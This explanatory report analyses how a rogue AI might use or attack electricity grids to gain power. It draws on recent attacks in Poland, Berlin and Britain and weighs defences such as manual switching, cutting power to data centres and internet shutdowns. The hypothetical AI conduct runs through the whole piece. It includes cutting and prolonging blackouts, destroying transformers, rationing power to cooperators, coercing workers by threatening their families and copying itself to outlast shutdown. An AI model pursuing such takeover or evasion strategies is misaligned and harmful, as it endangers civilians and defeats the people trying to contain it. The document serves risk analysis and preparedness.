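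How well defences would hold depends on how capable the AI is. A RAND paper is optimistic about protecting infrastructure from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to that paper, is less confident but still favours the attempt, partly because the same defences would help against people who misused such an AI. Nobody can test either view on a superintelligence, so evidence from human attackers is a much better guide to near-term systems than to more advanced ones.

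### Recent attacks and how long they lasted

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity team, concludes that their aim was purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson. But *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers disrupted only communications and that the supply of electricity and heat continued.

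In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that hackers had targeted a second heat-and-power plant the previous December. Investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened there. A grid company may therefore have to decide whether to trust its computers long before it knows what an intruder did to them.

Arsonists cut off far more people in Berlin on 3 January 2026, when they burned high-voltage cables in the southwest of the city. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost power. It was Berlin's longest outage since 1945, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supplies to 4,000 more customers and 180 businesses were restored* (2026) describes how the grid operator reconnected some customers by bringing in power from other parts of its network, and gave priority to care homes.

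| Time in Berlin | Households without power |
|---|---|
| Early on 3 January | 45,000 |
| Afternoon of 4 January | about 31,000 |
| 12:45 on 6 January | about 24,700 |
| 14:10 on 7 January | 0 |

All 74 affected care facilities had power again by 6 January, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026). The last customers were reconnected a little over four days after the fire, based on the time given in The Express Tribune's *Berlin power restored after blackout* (2026).

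The fire left at least 24,700 households without power for more than three days, which is about 1.8 million household-hours. The 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, the best-known computer attack on a grid, caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of lost power. By this measure, the fire did more harm, mainly because crews had to repair the cables before they could restore everyone's power.

Caracas lost power on the same day as Berlin, during the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Donald Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the lights, and US officials later told The New York Times that a cyberattack was responsible. They said that most residents had power back within minutes, but that some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was seized waited up to 36 hours. US forces also bombed targets in and around the city that night, so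 outsiders can't tell how much of the outage the cyberattack caused without a public technical investigation.

In July 2026, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports no noticeable effect on Britain's electricity supply. A government source called the plant "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity, according to World Israel News' *Iranian hackers shut down UK power plant for days* (2026).

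### Turning the power off

These attacks leave little doubt that an AI with enough skill and access could cut power to a town. It could plausibly black out a whole region too, because a few line failures can start a cascade, as they did in 2003.

AI systems are getting better at the skills needed to attack a grid. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them on a simulated industrial control system. Early models completed only a small part of the test, but by May 2026 the institute had reported that one model finished it in some attempts. No defenders try to stop the AI in the institute's simulations, so this result does not show that the same model could black out a well-guarded grid. But people can no longer safely dismiss the threat by assuming that AI lacks the technical skill.

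Several of the seven former officials and security experts interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) said utilities were vulnerable. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, said the expanding grid gave adversaries more to attack, though the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach (McDonnell, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, 2026).

A whole country would be a harder target, especially one as large as the United States, which has three main grids and thousands of utilities. The utilities' computers, procedures and staff differ, so access to one control room does not give an attacker access to another. The Washington Free Beacon opinion article *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* argues that AI weakens this protection because it can try thousands of simple attacks. That may well be right for small companies with few security staff. It is less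 convincing for the largest grid operators, although an attacker might not need access to all of them.

Newer grids have even more targets because they spread generation and control across many sites. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) finds that this forces an attacker to hit more of them, but does not present this as a complete defence. Companies called aggregators coordinate many small power sources, and some use AI to do so. An attacker who took over one large aggregator could affect thousands of sites at once.

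An AI might also gain control without an attack, because companies have good reasons to give it some. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that getting more capacity out of existing equipment costs less than building more. AI tools that advise operators can help do this, and some companies may eventually let the tools act on their own. If hundreds of companies bought the same AI system, one fault or hidden goal could affect them all, even though they would still look like separate operators. Using different suppliers and leaving the final switching decision to a person would preserve more of the protection that comes from having separate companies.

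### Keeping it off while crews respond

A blackout of a few hours would paralyze very few people for long. To prolong one, an AI would have to keep undoing the work of people who can disconnect its communication links and go to the equipment. Ukrainian crews restored power this way within hours in 2015. Staff at a typical substation can switch a circuit breaker to local control, which blocks remote commands, and then close it by hand. On newer equipment, some of those steps may depend on software the crew can't trust.

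Grid companies have fewer people for this than they once did, because remote control made most substation staff unnecessary. Suppose a company has 1,000 substations and 200 crews, and each visit takes three hours including travel:

1,000 ÷ 200 × 3 = 15 hours

The crews could visit every substation in less than a day, but in eight-hour shifts they could keep only about 67 staffed around the clock. One round of manual switching is therefore realistic for many companies, but running a whole automated grid by hand for weeks is not. The company would have to staff its most important substations and leave the switches at the others in one position.

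Power plants are harder to run by hand than switches. A gas turbine's computer adjusts the fuel many times a second, and solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronics that cannot work without software. Some older hydroelectric plants need much less software. Other plants can often run safely once disconnected from outside computer networks, but if the AI had also altered their own control computers, engineers would first have to reload the software or replace the computers.

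The British plant took four days to return, which a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ told Help Net Security could count as quick. If 500 plants each needed a specialist team for four days and a country had 50 teams, the work would take:

500 ÷ 50 × 4 = 40 days

But the first 50 plants would be running after four days, and engineers would start with the most useful ones. The likely result is a blackout followed by weeks of rationing, with some areas much worse off than others. A shortage of specialists could turn those weeks into months if the AI kept getting back into repaired plants.

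Other services have also kept running under manual control. World Israel News reports that attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026, and that some utilities switched to manual control. Water company staff can open a valve and watch a tank fill, but a grid needs continuous balancing across a large area, so manual control of a few water systems is little evidence of how long a grid could run that way.

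Government coordination might fail before repair crews do. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that the US government needs better leadership and cooperation between agencies even for smaller attacks. In RAND's exercises, players could not choose a response until they knew who was responsible, because they would have confronted China over a Chinese attack but needed its help against a rogue AI. They also identified measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating possibly compromised data centers and strengthening critical infrastructure's defences.

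North American companies practise for attacks in GridEx, an exercise that NERC holds every two years, most recently in November 2025. Responding to simulated cyber and physical attacks can expose outdated contact lists and unclear responsibilities before a real attack. The grid keeps running throughout the exercise, so GridEx is better evidence of how well people communicate than of whether tired crews could balance a grid by hand for a week.

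All of this assumes that crews can reach the equipment. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, stress that crews need rapid access to damaged substations to make them safe and begin repairs. An AI that controlled armed drones or robots could threaten those crews. Ukraine's workers have kept making repairs despite missile and drone attacks, though hundreds have died. Armed machines therefore might not stop repairs altogether, but they would make a long blackout far more likely than software alone could.

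### Destroying equipment that takes years to replace

An AI that destroyed enough equipment would no longer have to fight the crews for control, because the crews would have nothing to switch back on. Software can physically damage equipment. In a 2007 test, US government researchers used computer commands to wreck a diesel generator, and a computer attack later damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Neither case involved a large power transformer, and no publicly known cyberattack has destroyed one.

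GovAI examined physical damage as one of two routes and does not rule it out. Destroying a few transformers would cause a serious local problem, but keeping a large country without power for a year would probably require destroying hundreds, even with today's long waits for replacements. An AI would have to damage transformers with different designs and protection at almost the same time, before staff elsewhere realized what was happening and disconnected their own.

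*The Loss of Control Playbook* shows how much depends on assumptions about damage. To estimate the cost of an AI that jammed essential systems across the United States, it scales up the costs of Hurricanes Sandy and Maria to the whole country. Maria caused 90 billion dollars in damage, equal to 87 percent of Puerto Rico's annual output. The same share of a 30-trillion-dollar US economy would be about 26 trillion dollars.

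The comparison with Maria is too pessimistic unless the AI also destroys a large part of the network. Maria tore down the lines, whereas Spain's equipment survived its blackout. An AI that hid in firmware and only switched things off could make recovery much slower than Spain's, which took a day, but crews would not have to put up thousands of miles of new cable.

An AI could persuade or pay people to damage equipment. A few people can cause days of disruption without any control of the grid, as happened in Berlin. Wrecking a national grid would take more people, which would make it more likely that someone reported the plan. Using robots instead would avoid that risk if the AI could build or take over enough of them without anyone noticing.

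### Choosing who has electricity

An AI might find control of the grid most useful if it kept the grid working. It could supply its own data centers, the factories it needed and the people who cooperated, and cut off everyone else. Operators in Cuba and Ukraine already ration power in a similar way.

These cuts normally apply to whole streets or districts, so an AI cutting power to an army base might also cut it to the homes of workers the AI depended on. Where companies have installed smart meters that can disconnect a single household, the AI could choose its targets more precisely. Even then, a target might have a generator or solar panels, and armies and governments are among the customers most likely to have both.

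Rationing also requires people at power plants and substations to cooperate. They can shut down a generator by hand, refuse a fuel delivery or reconnect a local line without permission. An AI could threaten to cut off their families' power, and some people would probably give in, especially in winter. Others might conclude that they had more leverage than the AI. A government that rations electricity also has police, courts and some public consent, so Cuba's example does not show that an AI could ration it through control of the grid alone.

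Depriving civilians of power does not reliably make them obey. Wilde (2024) observes that Russia directed most of its cyberattacks on Ukraine over the past decade at civilians. Ukraine has kept fighting through those attacks and far worse damage from missiles, though with a great deal of outside help. If an AI controlled every country's grid, no population would have outside help, and nobody knows how long people would hold out.

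Selective control is therefore the most plausible way for an AI to gain lasting power over people through the grid, but it also depends the most on human help. If the AI gained that help gradually, by running the grid well for years and rewarding those who relied on it, people might never face a blackout that would prompt them to resist.

### What the AI itself would need

An AI that made the whole grid collapse would cut off most of the computers it could run on, because they need electricity too. Carnegie Mellon University calls the grid a strategic chokepoint because computing power depends directly on it. US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 20,000 megawatts. That was roughly 4 percent of the country's electricity, and data centers have grown since.

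Large data centers have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that typically have fuel for one to three days. At 270 litres an hour for each megawatt, a 100-megawatt data center would burn:

100 × 270 × 24 ≈ 650,000 litres a day

That is about 22 tanker loads every day. Supplying all US data centers at their 2023 level would take about 130 million litres of diesel a day, roughly a fifth of what the country normally uses. People would have to keep refining and delivering it while hospitals and water plants competed for the same fuel.

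Some new data centers have their own gas-fired power plants, so a grid collapse would not stop them immediately. They still need gas from pipelines and processing plants, some of which lose power when the grid fails, as happened in Texas in 2021. They also need mechanics to keep their cooling systems running, because a data center that loses its cooling has to shut down within minutes or hours even if it still has electricity.

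Solar panels and batteries would need no fuel. On a sunny day, each kilowatt of panels might produce 5 kilowatt-hours and take up 5 square metres, so a 100-megawatt data center would need:

2,400,000 ÷ 5 = 480,000 kilowatts of panels

480,000 × 5 = 2.4 million square metres

It would need more than that in winter, as well as a very large battery. Such a site could probably run for months with little attention, but it would be easy to find and hard to defend.

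A single copy of an AI needs far less. One running on a server that drew 10 kilowatts, including cooling, would need a battery and about 240 square metres of panels in good weather, roughly the area of a small warehouse roof. Vox points out that today's leading models already run across several data centers and that a rogue AI would probably copy itself to any others it could reach. A few copies might therefore survive a long blackout, but they would have much less computing power and would have trouble communicating with one another or anything else after the phone and internet networks failed.

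This dependence gives an AI a strong reason not to cause a total blackout, but it does not protect people from an AI that misjudges the consequences, like the one in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, or from one willing to lose most of its copies. The protection would also weaken as robots improved. Robots that could drive tankers and replace failed parts would let the AI's own sites keep running through a blackout of months. To keep them running for many years, the AI would also need mines, factories and chip plants that could run without people. Vermeer assumes in his analysis that a rogue AI can survive without human maintainers, but no AI system is known to be able to do so today.

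### Cutting power or networks to stop an AI

People might also switch off electricity to defend themselves. The mildest option would be to disconnect a data center running the AI at its own substation and stop its backup generators. Its neighbours could keep their power, but people might lose the websites, payment systems or hospital records it hosted. If staff could not reach the generators to stop them, the AI might keep running until the fuel ran out a day or more later.

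Cutting power to a whole region would kill people. The 2003 blackout caused about 11 excess deaths per million people in New York City. At the same rate, a similar blackout in a region of 10 million people would kill about 110, and more if the weather was very cold. A government might accept those deaths to stop an AI that threatened millions, but the blackout wouldn't stop it if copies were already running elsewhere.

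Vermeer left such local measures out of his analysis because he wanted options that the United States could use alone, quickly and worldwide. One option he considered was an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded above the atmosphere. He estimated that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to produce a strong pulse over the whole US mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A building with metal walls and no windows would cut the strength of the pulse tenfold, so many data centers might survive.

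The pulse could therefore do more harm to people than to the AI, because it might destroy the grid that hospitals and water plants depend on while the AI restores itself from protected backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and fire back. Vermeer concludes that using the pulse may not be viable, and that cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better if authorities knew where the AI was.

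Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. Networks in many countries would have to stop carrying traffic at roughly the same time, and private cables and satellites could keep some of them connected. Interfering with the system that looks up web addresses might be easier, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI that had stored the numerical addresses would not need to look them up. Vermeer notes that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it without using the internet.

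The harm from an internet shutdown would depend on how long it lasted. Payments, emergency services, traffic control and industrial control systems all use the internet, and many companies can no longer work without it. Grid crews would lose some of the communication links they need to restart plants, so a shutdown during a blackout could prolong the blackout. Vermeer expects severe harm if nobody has prepared, but does not estimate how many people would die.

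He also considers sending other AI programs to delete the rogue one or compete with it for computing power. This would disrupt people's electricity less, but a program strong enough to win might itself be hard to control. None of his options seems reliable, and he concludes that governments should prevent such an AI from appearing and agree in advance on how to respond if one does.

The players in RAND's exercises wanted similar preparations, including backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They also wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first, but Smith and colleagues report that nobody had a list, so the players used the government's broad categories of critical infrastructure. In a real crisis, officials without a better list might leave the AI's computers running or cut off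 a hospital by mistake.
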